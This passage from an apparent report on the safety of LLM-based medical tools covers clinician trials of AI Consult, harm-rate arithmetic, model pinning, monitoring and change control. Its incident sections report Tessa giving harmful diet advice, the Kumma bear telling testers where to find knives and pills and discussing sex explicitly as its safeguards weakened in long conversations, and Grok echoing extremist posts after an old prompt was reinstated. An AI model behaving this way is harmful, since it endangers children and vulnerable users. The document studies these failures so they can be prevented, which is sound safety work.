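AI Consult relies on clinicians to reject bad advice. The review of the first version roughly shows how well this worked. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, clinicians appeared to adopt 25 fully and 42 partly, and did not act on 48 (42 per cent). Where the clinician's original notes contained a risk, the tool's advice led to a full or partial correction in only 22 per cent of cases. The cases in which nothing changed included 362 with helpful advice.

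Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Part of the difference may come from how the reviewers counted. If the tool endorses a wrong prescription that is already in the notes, a clinician who does nothing counts as following the advice. Following helpful advice usually means changing a plan and perhaps explaining the change to the patient. The difference may therefore reflect reluctance to change plans more than attraction to bad advice. The result for the patient is the same either way, because the error stays in the notes.

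In the later trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had produced red alerts.

| Panel's judgement of the advice | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The last two rows add up to 4.2 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of these involved neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 involved advice that was mostly or definitely safe. Clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a drug being out of stock. Even so, these results give an integrator little reason to assume that a professional will reliably tell good advice from bad.

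How well people check also depends on how the organisation manages them. In Korom and colleagues' study, between 35 and 40 per cent of visits in both groups at first ended with an unresolved red signal, although only one group could see the signals. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them and showed them how they compared with one another. The share fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other, but the clinicians who left the most signals unresolved did not keep improving. A safety case that relies on people to act on warnings should therefore describe the training and supervision as well as the software. A clinic that installs the same tool without that support should expect weaker results.

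A clinician may not see a model's output even when it is correct. An infant who came to Penda with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had returned several red alerts that advised reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but this was early in the study, when the software did not display red alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Better advice from the model would not have helped, so the integrator has to test the display as part of the safety function and record when each alert appears and who acknowledges it.

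### What such a trial shows about the tool alone

A trial with a clinician in charge measures the clinician and the tool together. The chance that bad advice seriously harms a patient is roughly a product of three numbers:

P(harm) = P(bad advice) × P(clinician follows it) × P(serious harm if followed).

Suppose 7.8 per cent of visits produce bad advice and clinicians follow 58 per cent of it, as in the review of the first version. Suppose also that 1 in 100 pieces of bad advice that a clinician follows causes serious harm, a figure invented for this example. The tool would then seriously harm about 1 patient in 2,200. A trial with 4,693 patients would have a 12 per cent chance of seeing no such case, so seeing none would not rule out this rate of harm. If the same tool advised patients directly and they always followed its advice, it would seriously harm about 1 in 1,280. The trial did not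 measure how often the tool gave bad advice or how often it would harm patients it advised directly, so its result does not carry over to a product without the clinician.

A trial can also show little improvement from excellent advice if clinicians ignore much of it. That result is still what Penda needs, because it has to decide whether to give the tool to its existing clinicians.

The four sets of results on AI Consult also concern different things, and no integrator should pool them.

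| Evidence | Version and model | What the reviewers examined | Unsafe or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's audit | First version | 99 outputs from randomly chosen cases | 0 |
| Review of 2024 consultations | First version, GPT-4o, most detailed prompt | The first output in each of 1,469 consultations | 7.8% |
| Korom and colleagues' study | Second version, GPT-4o of August 2024 | 12 patient safety reports | None in which the advice created a new risk |
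| Randomised trial | Second version, GPT-4o of May 2025 | 1,000 outputs with red alerts | 4.2% |

The drop in recorded harmful advice from 7.8 to 4.2 per cent between the versions may not reflect a real improvement, because the reviewers, the rating scales and the selection of outputs also changed. The last sample contains only red alerts, so it measures how often an alert was bad but not how often the tool failed to raise one. Missing alerts are the most important failure in a tool meant to catch mistakes. The safety reports include three such cases. In one, the tool did not suggest a safer alternative to a drug unsuitable in early pregnancy.

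Korom and colleagues provide some evidence about missing alerts, because shadow mode also recorded the signals for clinicians without the tool. They compared the final colour in each category with the doctors' ratings of the same visits.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
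| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment are about twice as common after a red signal as after a green one, but the colours do not help predict errors in ordering tests. Doctors found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended green for treatment, so a green signal does not mean that a visit was free of errors. Some of those errors may be disagreements between doctors, who often rated the same visit differently. Many were presumably minor, so an integrator would need a separate count of the dangerous ones.

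The researchers in the randomised trial could run the tool on the stored notes of the 94 patients whose treatment failed in the group without it, and count how many would have produced a red alert before the patient went home. Running it on the notes of patients who recovered would show how many unnecessary alerts it would have raised. Clinicians without the tool probably wrote shorter notes, so the test might underestimate how well the tool works when clinicians know it needs detail.

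The integrator of the triage assistant could arrange a silent trial before launch. Patients would write to the assistant, which would ask its questions and record a rating. To protect the patients, a nurse would read every conversation and make the triage decision without seeing that rating. The integrator would later use hospital records to find out which patients had an emergency and how often the assistant missed one. At 50 emergencies a day, collecting 2,995 would take 60 days. Reading 1,000 conversations a day at six minutes each would take 100 hours of nurses' time, so the health service would need at least a dozen nurses on duty every day for two months.

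## Incidents, monitoring and changes of model

A silent trial tests the assistant as it is before launch. After launch, the integrator edits the prompt, the supplier replaces the model, and patients write things that nobody tested. Public records of incidents with other products show how such changes and untested inputs lead to failures. None of the best-documented cases concerns triage, but the triage assistant has parts similar to those that failed.

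### A helpline chatbot after an upgrade

The oldest case dates from 2023. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa, run by the company Cass. Tessa originally gave only answers that people had written in advance. An advocate reported that it had recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat, which can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA first dismissed the report, but deleted its statement when evidence supported the advocate, and removed the chatbot, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023).

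The cause was a change by the supplier. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have agreed to it (both statements reported by WYSU, 2023). NEDA also told Cheddar News that the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming".

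Whoever is right about the contract, any evidence about the scripted answers stopped applying when the new feature went live. A contract that forbids unannounced changes would help, but the charity also needed a way to detect them. This is easy for a scripted product, because ordinary code can flag any answer that is not in the script, but a product built on a language model has no script to check answers against.

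### A teddy bear with a choice of models

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested talking toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy. It ran on GPT-4o by default, but the owner could choose other models on a web page. Each choice in effect made it a different product that needed its own tests.

With the default model, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. Sometimes it also advised asking an adult in the same answer, much like the models that refused in words while carrying out the request. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual subjects explicitly and brought up new ones itself. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

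Two other toys did better. Miko 3, a small robot, normally did not remember earlier questions, so a long conversation could not gradually weaken its rules. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name, remembered more but still kept to its limits in long conversations. Curio did not disclose which model it used, so the comparison cannot show whether Grok's prompt, filters or model made the difference.

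OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. OpenAI had told Murray and colleagues that it monitors its services for violations, but it suspended FoloToy only after they published their findings. FoloToy paused sales, audited its products, strengthened its content moderation and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system. By late November, Kumma was on sale again, according to Malay Mail (2025).

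The list of models for Kumma now included GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, infers that replacing GPT-4o accounted for most of the improvement. That is possible, but FoloToy changed the filters and rules at about the same time and included no test results in its announcement. Landymore also attributes the answers about knives and pills to a model from another supplier, Mistral, but Murray and colleagues obtained them with GPT-4o. Anyone compiling incidents from news reports could easily blame the wrong model.

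For a medical product, such a suspension would be as dangerous as an outage of the supplier's service, and it may come without the notice suppliers normally give before retiring a model.

### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

xAI makes both the Grok model and the Grok bot on the social network X, so it is not an integrator in the usual sense. But its best-known failure arose in a part that integrators also control. On 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, and the update brought back instructions that the company had discarded. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's account. The bot then copied the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. According to The Decoder, the instructions told it not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, and xAI blamed the prompt rather than the model.

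xAI says it noticed the responses the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the bot off, removed the old code and published the new system prompt. A fault of that length in the triage assistant could cover a whole night's service and all 50 of its emergencies.

The old wording may have been partly deliberate. The Decoder also reports tests by the *New York Times*, which found that by 6 July xAI had already told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. The tests also show that a prompt edit can work unevenly. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly about government and the economy, but its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

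Earlier in 2025, an xAI employee had added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Users spotted it because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, and the company removed it. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, argued that the system was working as it should (Fortune, 2025). Publication exposed the edit only after it had gone live. If a second person had had to approve the edit, it might never have reached users.

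When users asked Grok 4, released in July 2025, for its surname, it searched the internet and repeated an offensive nickname from a viral joke about Grok. The joke had changed the search results, so the answer could change without anyone changing the model, the prompt or the code. xAI's remedy was to edit the prompt again, according to Simon Willison's weblog, which quotes the company's explanation.

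### From incidents to failure rates

One incident is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen, and a detailed account also shows how it happened, but neither shows how often it happens. The toy tests by Murray and colleagues, for example, do not measure how often the toys give bad answers. The testers chose questions likely to cause trouble and describe their results as only a sample of the responses, and the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions.

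A count of incidents does not show how often a product fails, because the number of uses and the share of failures that people report are usually unknown. Suppose a newspaper finds ten failures of a product. If people used it 10,000 times and reported every failure, it failed once in 1,000 uses. If they used it 10 million times and reported one failure in 100, it failed about once in 10,000 uses. A product with more users will also tend to have more incidents, even if it is safer.

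A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the triage assistant misses 1 emergency in 100, and families report 1 miss in 10 because the other patients recover or their families never connect the outcome with the advice. In a month with 1,500 emergencies, the assistant will miss about 15, and there is a 22 per cent chance that the integrator will receive no reports.

### What pinning the model leaves free to change

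An integrator pins a model by requesting one release by its dated name. Many suppliers also offer an undated name that switches to newer releases. Zhao cites a study by Chen and others that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A dated name fixes only the model, so other parts of the product can still change.

| What changes | Example | Does pinning the model prevent it? |
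|---|---|---|
| The release behind an undated name | The supplier moves the name to a newer model | Yes |
| The supplier's classifier | The biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, retrained in August 2026 | No |
| A feature the supplier adds | Tessa's question-and-answer feature | No |
| The integrator's own code or prompt | The old instructions in Grok's prompt | No |
| Web pages or documents that the model searches | The joke about Grok's name | No |
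| The patients | A new virus, or a new brand name for a drug | No |

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, also points out that changes to the model, the prompt or the searched documents can alter a regulated product's behaviour even when the surrounding program stays the same. A maker that records only code changes will therefore miss many of the changes that matter.

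Pinning also works only until the supplier retires the model. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That year, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before removing GPT-4.5 Preview from its API. Suppliers can revise such terms, so an integrator should try to negotiate a contractual notice period long enough to test a successor.

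An integrator that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model has no such deadline, and it decides when to change any classifier around the model. But it has to maintain the computers and software that run the model. Updating that software can slightly alter the arithmetic and occasionally change a token in the output, so the integrator should pin the software version too. A frozen model also has no information about drugs that came on the market after its training.

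### Starting the count again

Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 emergencies without a miss. At 50 emergencies a day, these take about 60 days to collect, so sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is barely enough. The last emergency would arrive on the final day, before the hospital had confirmed the diagnosis. A test plan that permits one miss needs 4,742 emergencies, or 95 days.

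An integrator that changes the product often may never reach the target. The table shows what a run without misses would support if every change restarted the count.

| Time between changes | Emergencies observed | Miss rate that a clean run supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 350 | Below 1 in 117 |
| 30 days | 1,500 | Below 1 in 500 |
| 60 days | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 year | 18,250 | Below 1 in 6,000 |

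Even these figures are best cases, because the evidence is strongest just before the next change makes it obsolete. An integrator that corrects its prompt every week gets the quick repairs that make prompts attractive, but it can never support a claim stronger than about 1 in 117 from live use alone.

After a change, a developer can save time by arguing that some of the old evidence still applies. This is easiest when the change cannot affect the part that the evidence covers. For example, if the advice for colds is stored in ordinary code and the model never receives it, a doctor can rewrite it without changing the model's ratings. An edit to the system prompt could change the ratings, because every later token depends on the prompt.

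Replaying stored conversations through the new model takes hours instead of months, but the questions in them came from the old model. If the new model would have left out the question about the man's jaw, the replay won't show that. A shadow copy running alongside the live assistant has the same limitation, because the patient answers only the live version's questions. This is less of a problem for AI Consult's shadow mode, because clinicians decide what to ask.

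Zhao notes that conventional software engineering has methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next. A simple one counts each old success as a fraction of a new one. If the integrator counts 2,995 old successes at half their value, it needs about 1,500 new emergencies, or 30 days. If it counts them at a tenth, it needs about 2,700, or 54 days. The weight is hard to justify, but results from earlier model changes would help. If new releases had missed patients whom the old ones caught, that would be a reason to give the old successes almost no weight. Without such a history, a health service could reasonably insist on a full count of new emergencies, even if the prompt appears to let the integrator change models freely.

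### Noticing a change in service

The integrator also needs to detect unannounced changes. Zhou recommends repeating fixed sets of questions with known answers over time, and monitoring the system in use. These recommendations draw on work with a question-answering assistant in software for clinical trials, and Zhou does not measure how many faults such tests would catch.

A nightly run of 200 recorded cases could easily fail to detect a small change, even if all 200 were emergencies. If an unannounced change doubled the miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the assistant would still have a 67 per cent chance of rating all 200 correctly. Repeating the run on the same cases would hardly help.

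Daily totals have a similar weakness. If the assistant normally rates about 50 of its 1,000 patients a day as emergencies, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about seven. A fall to 20 would be obvious on the first day, so this check would detect a breakdown as severe as Grok's. But a rise in the miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would remove less than one emergency rating every two days, too small a change to see in the totals.

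To find smaller changes, somebody has to look for missed patients directly. A nurse could read 100 conversations a day, chosen at random from the 950 or so that the assistant did not rate as emergencies. If the assistant missed 1 in 100 emergencies, she would find a missed one about every 19 days, and the assistant would miss nine or ten patients in that time. Hospital records would reveal more of them, but weeks later. Monitoring can therefore limit how long a fault lasts, but it cannot replace testing before a change goes live.

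Results can change even when the assistant has not. Zhao separates changes in the product, in how people use it, and in how reviewers judge it. If recorded misses double in January, the supplier may have altered the model, a flu epidemic may have brought in different patients, or a new doctor may be applying a stricter standard. Having the new doctor rate some cases from December would test the last explanation.

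### Tracing a failure through the supply chain

When the integrator does find a missed emergency, it has to work out which part failed. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that current audits are poorly suited to this. Audits of the model examine it outside the product, and audits of the finished product may detect a failure without showing where it arose. Each company also sees mainly the parts it manages.

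Neumann and Singh's example is an invented mental health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a second company's classifier labels the combined text a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employer receives a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Testing the classifier on the employee's message alone might have found nothing wrong, because the messages added by the database caused the error. Neumann and Singh do not measure how common such effects are, but the empty transcript that led a model to steer a car left is a real example of one component's output causing an error in the next.

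A useful audit of the triage assistant would follow a single message through every step. The integrator can store the patient's text, the full prompt as sent, the name of the model release, any notice that the supplier's classifier intervened, the raw output, and what the wrapper did with that output. An investigator could then see whether the mention of an aching jaw was lost before the message reached the model, or whether the model received it and still answered "routine". Such records contain sensitive medical information, so the integrator would have to restrict access.

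The log does not record what happens inside the supplier's systems. Open weights would expose the model itself, but Neumann and Singh point out that the software around an open model can still be hidden. Buyers often know even less. In January 2026, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) complained to toy companies that they were not open enough about which models they used and how they had tested their products. A health service that buys a triage assistant could require both disclosures in the contract.

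### Approval for changes in advance

Regulators have begun to allow for products that change. In the United States, the maker of an authorised medical device normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA approve specified changes in advance, so the maker can carry them out without a new application. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

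Such a plan would suit a longer word list or a lower age limit, because the integrator knows exactly what will change and how to test it. Replacing a rented model with a successor that does not exist yet is harder to describe. The integrator could at least set the test in advance, for example 2,995 emergencies in shadow mode without a miss, plus a check of the new model's questions. The supplier would need to commit to giving notice longer than the test takes, keeping both releases available while it runs, and not changing a release or its classifiers without changing the name.

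Some researchers want to update the whole safety case automatically. Xiaofei Zhao (not the Zhao who writes on reliability) proposes in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* storing each safety claim in a form that software can read. A claim records the property, the measure, the result, the test conditions, and a *hash* of the tested component. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. Before a release, software compares the claims with a safety policy and blocks the release if a required claim is missing or too weak. In one example, the policy requires a score above 0.90 for finding the right documents and above 0.95 for resisting attempts to bypass the rules.

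An integrator could do part of this now by having the wrapper hash the complete system prompt before every call and block any version that nobody has approved. This check would probably have stopped Grok's old instructions on the first call. Doing the same for a rented model would require the supplier to attach to each reply a signed code identifying the weights, classifiers and settings that produced it.

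Combining the claims is harder. When two models vote, Xiaofei Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower of their two scores as a cautious estimate. That estimate would be too high for steps that follow one another. If the assistant asked the right questions for 80 per cent of patients and rated 60 per cent of conversations correctly, the lower score would be 60 per cent. But both steps would succeed for only 48 per cent of patients if the errors were independent, and for as few as 40 per cent if they never coincided. The framework allows other rules, but somebody has to choose the right one for each connection. Xiaofei Zhao's demonstration shows that a prototype can block a release that breaks its policy, but not that the releases it permits are safe.

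Blocking a release also works only if the previous version can stay in service, and a rented model can stay only until its retirement date. If the successor fails its test and the old model is retired, the integrator needs a fallback it has already tested, such as an open-weight model on its own computers, or the ten yes-or-no questions with enough nurses to answer everyone who presses "yes".
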